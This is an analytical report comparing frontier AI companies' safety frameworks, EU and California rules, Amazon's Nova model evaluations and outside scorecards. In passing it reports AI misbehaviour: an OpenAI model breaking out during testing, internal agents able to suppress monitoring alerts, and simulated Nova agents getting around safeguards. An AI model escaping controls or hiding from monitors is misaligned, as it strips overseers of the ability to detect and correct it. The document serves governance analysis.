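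The EU Code kept more of the original commitment, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Its tiers generalize Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's grades and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Signatories must include a tier that no current model has reached, much as Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each safety level before training models at the level below. The Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points", which companies can set by time or training compute, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done.

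By 2025 the same ideas were also in the Seoul commitments and METR's reports, so none of this shows which documents the drafters consulted.

### How the legal terms returned

Microsoft is the most open about how the law has in turn influenced its framework. In its February 2026 change log, it names the EU Code, the RAISE Act and California's law as the background to its revision. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two of the Code's four risks that its framework had lacked, and changed the framework's scope to match the laws.

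The revision also loosened some of Microsoft's promises. Microsoft switched from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it yearly "to align with regulatory obligations", and it gave itself 30 days to publish a material revision, the same limit as in SB 53. Neither law required Microsoft to replace its own stricter timetable with the legal minimum.

Google DeepMind's framework now has a section headed "Risk Acceptance Determination", where the Code uses "systemic risk acceptance determination". The company may have taken the heading from the Code or from the August 2025 template by METR (2025), which also left out "systemic". The clause on updates is closer to the Code and uses almost the same words. Google DeepMind will review its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence has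 been "materially undermined". The borrowed clause is useful because it requires the company to check whether it followed its framework as well as whether the framework is still suitable.

xAI's June 2026 framework has the most legal language and the least detail. xAI credits the Code in two footnotes, and divides risk analysis into the same five parts in the same order. Under the first part, the Code suggests methods such as web searches, literature reviews, market analyses and reviews of training data. xAI lists these methods in the same order as its own.

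But some of xAI's wording came from other companies. Its definition of harmful manipulation matches Google DeepMind's almost word for word, although xAI credits the Code for terminology in a footnote to it. The definition covers models with "high manipulative capabilities" that people could misuse to cause large-scale harm. xAI's description of CBRN risk also matches Google DeepMind's.

xAI's section on accepting risk contains two consecutive sentences, 53 words in all, that are identical to a passage OpenAI had published a month earlier. In them, each company says "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI then sets out its tiers, but xAI has none. The two companies may have used the same law firm or template, but direct copying is the simplest explanation. Either way, xAI took a sentence about applying a standard without including the standard.

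OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale. In April 2026, Google DeepMind called its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" and warned that it "may be substantially changed over time". In May, OpenAI used the same phrases to describe "this risk tier" for manipulation, although it had not defined a tier for that risk.

The table shows what each company has published for the four risks in the Code.

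| Company | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers | Three tiers, partly exploratory | None |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracked and critical levels | Critical level | Tracked level for stealth, critical levels for AI research | Exploratory critical level |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Four grades | Four grades | None yet | None yet |
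| xAI, June 2026 | None | None | None | None |

The gaps prevent outsiders from checking whether a company has the measurable tiers it promised. They don't prove that the company has broken the Code, because the AI Office receives the full framework and the public may see only a summary.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, under a title Microsoft had used since February 2025. The shared title is weak evidence of borrowing, since "frontier" and "governance" are both common in this field. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing Responsible Scaling Policies but doesn't mention Microsoft.

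The document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where the company goes beyond what the law requires.

Much of the new document comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the framework's High threshold and Tier 3 repeats its Critical threshold, including the comparison with a CDC Class A agent. Tier 3 for cyberattacks also repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has therefore put its own thresholds into a document that California can enforce.

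The new document also sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. Following SB 53, it includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

However, OpenAI didn't carry over the duties attached to each threshold, such as its promise to halt development at Critical. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. It neither promises to halt at Tier 3 nor lists the safeguards each tier requires. It promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk, but decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

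California can fine a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the newer document as that framework. If OpenAI broke the halt promise, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy. The state might answer that OpenAI describes its practices through both documents together, or that the promise itself was misleading. No court has settled the point, but OpenAI's strictest commitment appears to be outside the document with the clearest legal force.

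Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 too, and Google DeepMind cites it in the first footnote of Version 3.1. Keeping two documents is reasonable if a company wants to experiment with promises beyond the law, but readers then need to check which document contains a promise before assuming a regulator can enforce it.

### Firm promises and vague ones

SB 53 makes precise promises riskier for companies. If xAI had released a model covered by the law in early 2026 that exceeded its old 50 percent limit on dishonesty, California could have compared two numbers and sought a fine. Under xAI's current framework, the state would have to show that the company hadn't followed its own "overall judgment". xAI's lawyers would much prefer to defend the second case. This doesn't prove that xAI removed its limits for legal reasons, and the version it published just before the law took effect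 still had them.

An early dispute showed how ambiguity can help a company. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It argued that the disputed additional safeguards applied only to models with a kind of autonomy that this one lacked, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). It also acknowledged that its framework was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group, objected that OpenAI was blaming the criteria when it should have followed its plan or updated the plan before the release.

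Updating the framework wouldn't necessarily have protected the public, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for it. The law punishes a company for breaking its framework, but lets the company change the framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. A company could therefore weaken a threshold, release a model and only then explain why.

Other provisions push companies towards clearer drafting. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The EU Code requires measurable tiers, which gives regulators a reason to reject phrases like "when necessary". California still hasn't settled how much detail a framework needs, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in November. The state's answer could matter more than the law's original wording. If officials accept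 general descriptions, a company that publishes a precise threshold takes on a legal risk that rivals with vaguer frameworks avoid.

### Enforcement

The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the original timetable, under which the AI Office could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones. OpenAI and xAI both issued their new frameworks in the ten weeks before 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, fines for these companies can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

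California's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The framework duty applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so one fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Repeated violations could cost more, but the publicity would probably hurt the largest developers more than a single fine.

The state's main action so far goes well beyond such fines. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of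 creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Neither accusation depends on SB 53, because a state can sue over a public nuisance or a deceptive promise whether or not a company has a frontier AI framework. The suit therefore offers little evidence of how a court would read a capability threshold, but it shows that a voluntary safety promise can also create legal risk.

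SB 53 may also have been a poor fit for the breach itself. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries and harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's model broke out during testing, with no reported injuries. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's later finding that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, which is closer to the definition.

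California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's main definitions, including which models and companies the law covers, by 1 January 2027. Congress could make a larger change, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal in November 2025 to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill. Congress left the proposal out of the final bill. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still described California's experience as evidence for a future federal policy.

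## Evidence from model releases and outside reviews

What a company does with a real model is better evidence than the wording of its thresholds. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. Amazon has published two evaluations of its Nova models against its three Critical Capability Thresholds, and both times it concluded that the model was below all of them.

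### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

Amazon published the first evaluation, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, in July 2025. It covered Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model for text, images and video. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used automated benchmarks for each threshold, then had people question the model or judge its work.

Nova Premier did well on the biology benchmarks. It correctly answered 84 percent of the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and it fixed 48 percent of a set of faulty laboratory instructions, up from 34 percent for its predecessor, Nova Pro.

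Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then gave the model 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. Nova Premier refused 17 percent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the other 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. Amazon reports this as a 61 percent failure rate, which implies that the experts marked about 72 prompts this way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

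Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological weapons threshold. That seems fair, but the study didn't test whether a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon, which is what the threshold covers. Experts read the model's answers, and no novices tried to complete a task. Amazon called the analysis exploratory and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

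Amazon tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with 40 hacking puzzles, in which it has to recover hidden text. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but did not solve more of the puzzles. Amazon's own security teams also tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that would evade detection and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source software. They judged the model safe because it "demonstrates capable guardrails", meaning that it refused or a filter blocked the attempt.

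That reasoning is mistaken because Amazon's threshold concerns what a model can do, and guardrails are what Amazon must add if the model can do it. In one puzzle, Nova Premier worked out how to attack a program through the way Python loads stored objects, but a filter stopped it before it wrote the attack. Amazon treated this as a sign that the model had limited potential for real attacks, but a filter wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights. Microsoft's written rules leave room for the same mistake in its pre-mitigation scores, but Amazon's mistake affected the evaluation of a model it was selling.

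The evidence on AI research is stronger. Amazon ran Nova Premier on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a damaged language model. It found the fault and worked out how many layers the damaged model had, but the version it submitted crashed. METR read the full transcripts for six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was clearly worse than the reference solution. METR thought better prompting or modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change its verdict. Amazon's threshold requires a model to replace human researchers entirely, so Nova Premier was far below it.

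METR also noticed that Amazon had left its filters on during some of the trials. It recommended repeating some tests with the safeguards off, in case they had hidden what the model could do.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research project. AI judges flagged unsafe behaviour, such as getting around safeguards, in 56 percent of the scenarios, compared with 33 percent for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a critical threshold, but didn't explain what would have.

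### Nova 2.0 Lite and the radiological result

Krishna, Memelli and colleagues reported the second evaluation in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (January 2026). The table lists both models' scores beside the example limits in xAI's February 2025 draft.

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | xAI's example limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 84% | 82% | 65% |
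| ProtocolQA (faulty laboratory instructions) | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| BioLP-bench (mistakes in laboratory instructions) | 23% | 24% | 20% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles), without hints | 2.5% | 10% | 30% |

Both Nova models would have exceeded three of xAI's five limits. This doesn't mean they are dangerous, because xAI only offered the figures as examples. But a company that used those figures could have stopped a release over a score that Amazon accepted, so Amazon can't have based its verdict on the benchmarks alone.

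Nemesys ran a much larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants. It concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it found "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans.

It isn't obvious how those findings fit together. The threshold requires "material" uplift, and Amazon doesn't explain why meaningful uplift wasn't material. The word "overall" is also odd, because the framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", so enough help with any one kind of weapon should cross the threshold. Amazon's best defence is probably that a better plan is still a long way from a working weapon. That may well be right, but readers can't check it without knowing how much the plans improved.

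Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics, although it reported no test of the new filters. The change is the clearest sign in either evaluation that the framework affected a product. The threshold didn't require it, since the model was below it, but Amazon found the problem in a study it had run because of the framework.

The hacking tests were more realistic than before. Testers used Hack The Box, a training service with simulated company networks, and had the model work first alone, then with extra information, and then as a human tester's assistant. Amazon reports only one figure from these tests, an improvement "within 10% of human baseline" in cloud security.

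Amazon also describes its cyber threshold in two ways in the same evaluation. It first defines the threshold as help that lets a "non-expert" find and exploit valuable flaws. In the results, it refers to help for "moderately skilled actors", which matches the framework. The first description requires a more capable model, because a non-expert needs more help. Nova 2.0 Lite probably met neither description, since it solved only 4 of the 40 hacking puzzles without hints and 6 with them, but a stronger model could meet the second without meeting the first.

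METR reviewed the AI research results again, this time relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon shared. Amazon also told METR the longest possible gap between using the model internally and releasing it, and gave it information to help rule out severe under-testing. METR agreed that the model was below the threshold. Amazon didn't say whether it had followed METR's earlier advice to run tests with the safeguards off.

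### How Amazon got from scores to a verdict

Amazon doesn't give a pass mark for any test in either evaluation. For Nova Premier, it sent prompts and answers to outside assessors such as Nemesys and METR for a "final assessment" of whether the model was within the thresholds. Amazon's own security teams judged the cyber results. The verdicts therefore depended on expert judgment, informed by benchmarks and by comparisons with older Nova models.

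Relying on judgment is reasonable here, because no benchmark can show by itself that a novice could deploy a weapon. xAI's experience with MASK also suggests that a precise number can measure the wrong thing. But Amazon didn't say in advance what result would have put a model above a threshold. Readers learn that Nova 2.0 Lite passed but not how close it came to a threshold, so they can't tell whether the next model is likely to cross one.

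Amazon also didn't publish the backgrounds of the 800 participants, the tools available to any comparison group, or the size of the radiological uplift. It made the outside support sound broader than it was by writing that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR's printed statement covers only the AI research threshold, and Amazon names no outside reviewer for cyberattacks.

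Nova 2.0 Lite is one of four models that Amazon introduced as Nova 2. Amazon promised safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available, but it seems to have published none. It may still be running the tests. In its submission to an international reporting scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it evaluates Nova models against its thresholds and adds safeguards before deploying any that reach them. It also says it uses outside experts "where appropriate", so it could test a model without them.

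The two evaluations show that Amazon tested models against its thresholds. They don't show what Amazon would do if a model crossed a threshold, because it hasn't reported a model that did. Meta's record is more informative here because Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's high threshold, so Meta had to judge its safeguards adequate before releasing the model.

### Microsoft's missing grades

Microsoft now has many models of its own to assess. It launched seven under the name MAI in June 2026 and announced another group in November in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). In the June announcement, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI says its models share "the same evaluation framework", but this may not be the Frontier Governance Framework.

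In the 2025 edition of that framework, Microsoft promised to publish information about a model's capabilities, the relevant evaluations and its risk classification. A search for the MAI models' risk grades, which range from low to critical, found none. Microsoft may have published them in a model card, technical paper or transparency report. Some of the models may have no grade, because Microsoft grades only models that show frontier capabilities in its first round of tests.

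In its submission to the reporting scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft lists its tracked capabilities and says it applies mitigations to bring risk to "an appropriate level". This describes the process in general terms, but without a grade for a particular model, outsiders can't tell whether the four-step scale Microsoft took from OpenAI has ever delayed or changed a release.

### A review of twelve frameworks

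The most detailed outside review is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compared twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It used 65 weighted criteria and scored each from 0 percent, if the company didn't mention it, to 100 percent. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

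The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification is about finding possible harms and working out how they could happen. Risk analysis is about deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds to match. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. These are the scores in the March 2026 version:

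| Company | Overall score | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |

The median score for all twelve companies was 18 percent. A company that adopted the highest-scoring provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying more from each other. Even that framework would miss almost half the marks, but the criteria describe an ideal that SaferAI didn't expect such a young industry to meet yet.

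All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. For example, a company could promise to keep the yearly chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent. None of the twelve combined a probability with a level of harm like this. OpenAI came closer than most because it puts figures on severe harm, but it doesn't say how likely that harm would have to be for it to withhold a model.

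If a company hasn't decided how much risk is too much, nobody can check whether it set its thresholds at the right level, and this affects everything that depends on them.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for dangers they hadn't already listed, and the others scored at most 10 percent. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent.

### How far to trust the scores

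Stelling and colleagues mostly scored whether a commitment was present, and they acknowledge that they couldn't judge its quality. A company could define a threshold clearly, set it far too high and still score well. Amazon got 74 percent for its security measures, the highest of the twelve companies. It scored well largely because its framework has a detailed security appendix, though the appendix isn't tied to particular thresholds.

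Some of the individual scores are hard to accept. xAI got 50 percent for its policy on halting development, although it had said only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system. Microsoft promised to pause development if it couldn't sufficiently reduce a risk, but got no more than 25 percent. xAI's August 2025 policy set a measurable limit for its safeguards on restricted biology and chemistry questions, although the reviewers wrote that no company had set one.

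SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. The reviewers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the reviewers were too generous.

The scores also predate some framework updates. The reviewers assessed Anthropic's Version 2.2, which the company has since replaced, and their quotations from Microsoft's framework match the 2025 edition. Microsoft's 2026 edition describes risk models that consider particular scenarios, attackers and technical bottlenecks. This might raise the company's 7 percent score for risk identification, the lowest figure in the table.

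These problems don't change the broad result, because the overall scores are too low for a few disputed marks to matter much and the reviewers' evidence on risk tolerance is easy to check against the frameworks. The ranking is less reliable. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

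### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers both written policies and conduct. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies, but not Amazon or Microsoft. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

The institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Their thresholds rarely included numbers, and it was often unclear who could stop a release. For instance, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against executives' wishes.

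The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because they found no procedure linking a breach to a deployment decision. This criticism was too harsh as a reading of the written framework, since xAI's two limits had been conditions for deployment, but the release of Grok Code Fast 1 makes it fair in practice.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI paused some of its work that August. That pause shows that a company may still stop work after weakening its commitment, though it doesn't restore the old promises.

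The index isn't fully independent of SaferAI's review. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the section on frameworks, although its own panel decided the grades. The criticism of vague thresholds in both reviews therefore rests partly on the same research. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That indicator is in a different section, so it affects a company's overall grade more than its grade for frameworks.

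### Did the later companies leave out the hard parts?

One explanation for the weak frameworks is that later companies adopted the familiar terms and left out the demanding parts. Another is that the source frameworks were already vague, and the later companies copied that vagueness. Companies with less capable models may also have had less reason to write detailed plans.

SaferAI's overall scores partly support the first explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 29 percent, while the nine later companies average about 16 percent. Microsoft took its scale from OpenAI but scored 18 percent, compared with OpenAI's 33 percent.

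For risk identification, Amazon scored 11 percent and Microsoft 7 percent, compared with 22 to 32 percent for the three source companies. Amazon's low score is consistent with its omission of Google DeepMind's search for paths to harm. That search is difficult, and a company can publish a threshold without doing it.

The evidence on risk tolerance favours the view that later frameworks inherited their weaknesses from earlier ones. Only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10 percent, so Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks contained almost nothing on the subject to copy. The same is true of safeguards against loss of control, where the highest score was OpenAI's 30 percent. Amazon left out much of Google DeepMind's method but scored only two points lower overall, partly because it scored higher on governance, with 21 percent to Google DeepMind's 12.

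However, the scores may exaggerate how much weakness the later companies inherited, because SaferAI assessed newer versions of the source frameworks than those companies could have copied. In 2023 OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but its 2025 framework omits that promise. Microsoft could still have copied it in February 2025, and SaferAI gave Microsoft no more than 10 percent for finding unknown risks. Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer after Amazon published its own. Google DeepMind's Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review its decisions, and Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

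Amazon's testing suggests that it borrowed more than vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine leading companies and found that none had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. Amazon wasn't among the nine, but it had commissioned such a trial of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 people. It disclosed too little about the trial for outsiders to judge its quality.

The argument from capability is strongest for Amazon's cyber threshold. Nova Premier solved 1 of 40 hacking puzzles without hints, while Grok 4 scored 43 percent on a version of the same benchmark. A company with a model that weak has little immediate need for a detailed plan to contain one that can hack at an expert level. Magic, Naver and Cohere, whose models are all less capable than the leaders', had the three lowest scores in SaferAI's review.

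G42, the main counterexample, isn't among the leading developers either, but with SaferAI's help it scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considered the frontier. SaferAI suggests such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, having weaker models can lead a company to write either a more or a less detailed framework.

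A company also has good reason to write its plan while its models are still weak, and Microsoft has less time to do so than it did in 2025. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on a test set from OpenAI. The test measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

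Suleyman put MAI-2 Base "in the same ballpark" as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Microsoft can no longer attribute gaps in its framework to having weaker models, and the 2026 edition still has no defined grades for loss of control. However, predicting text well doesn't prove that a model can help with a weapon or escape human control.
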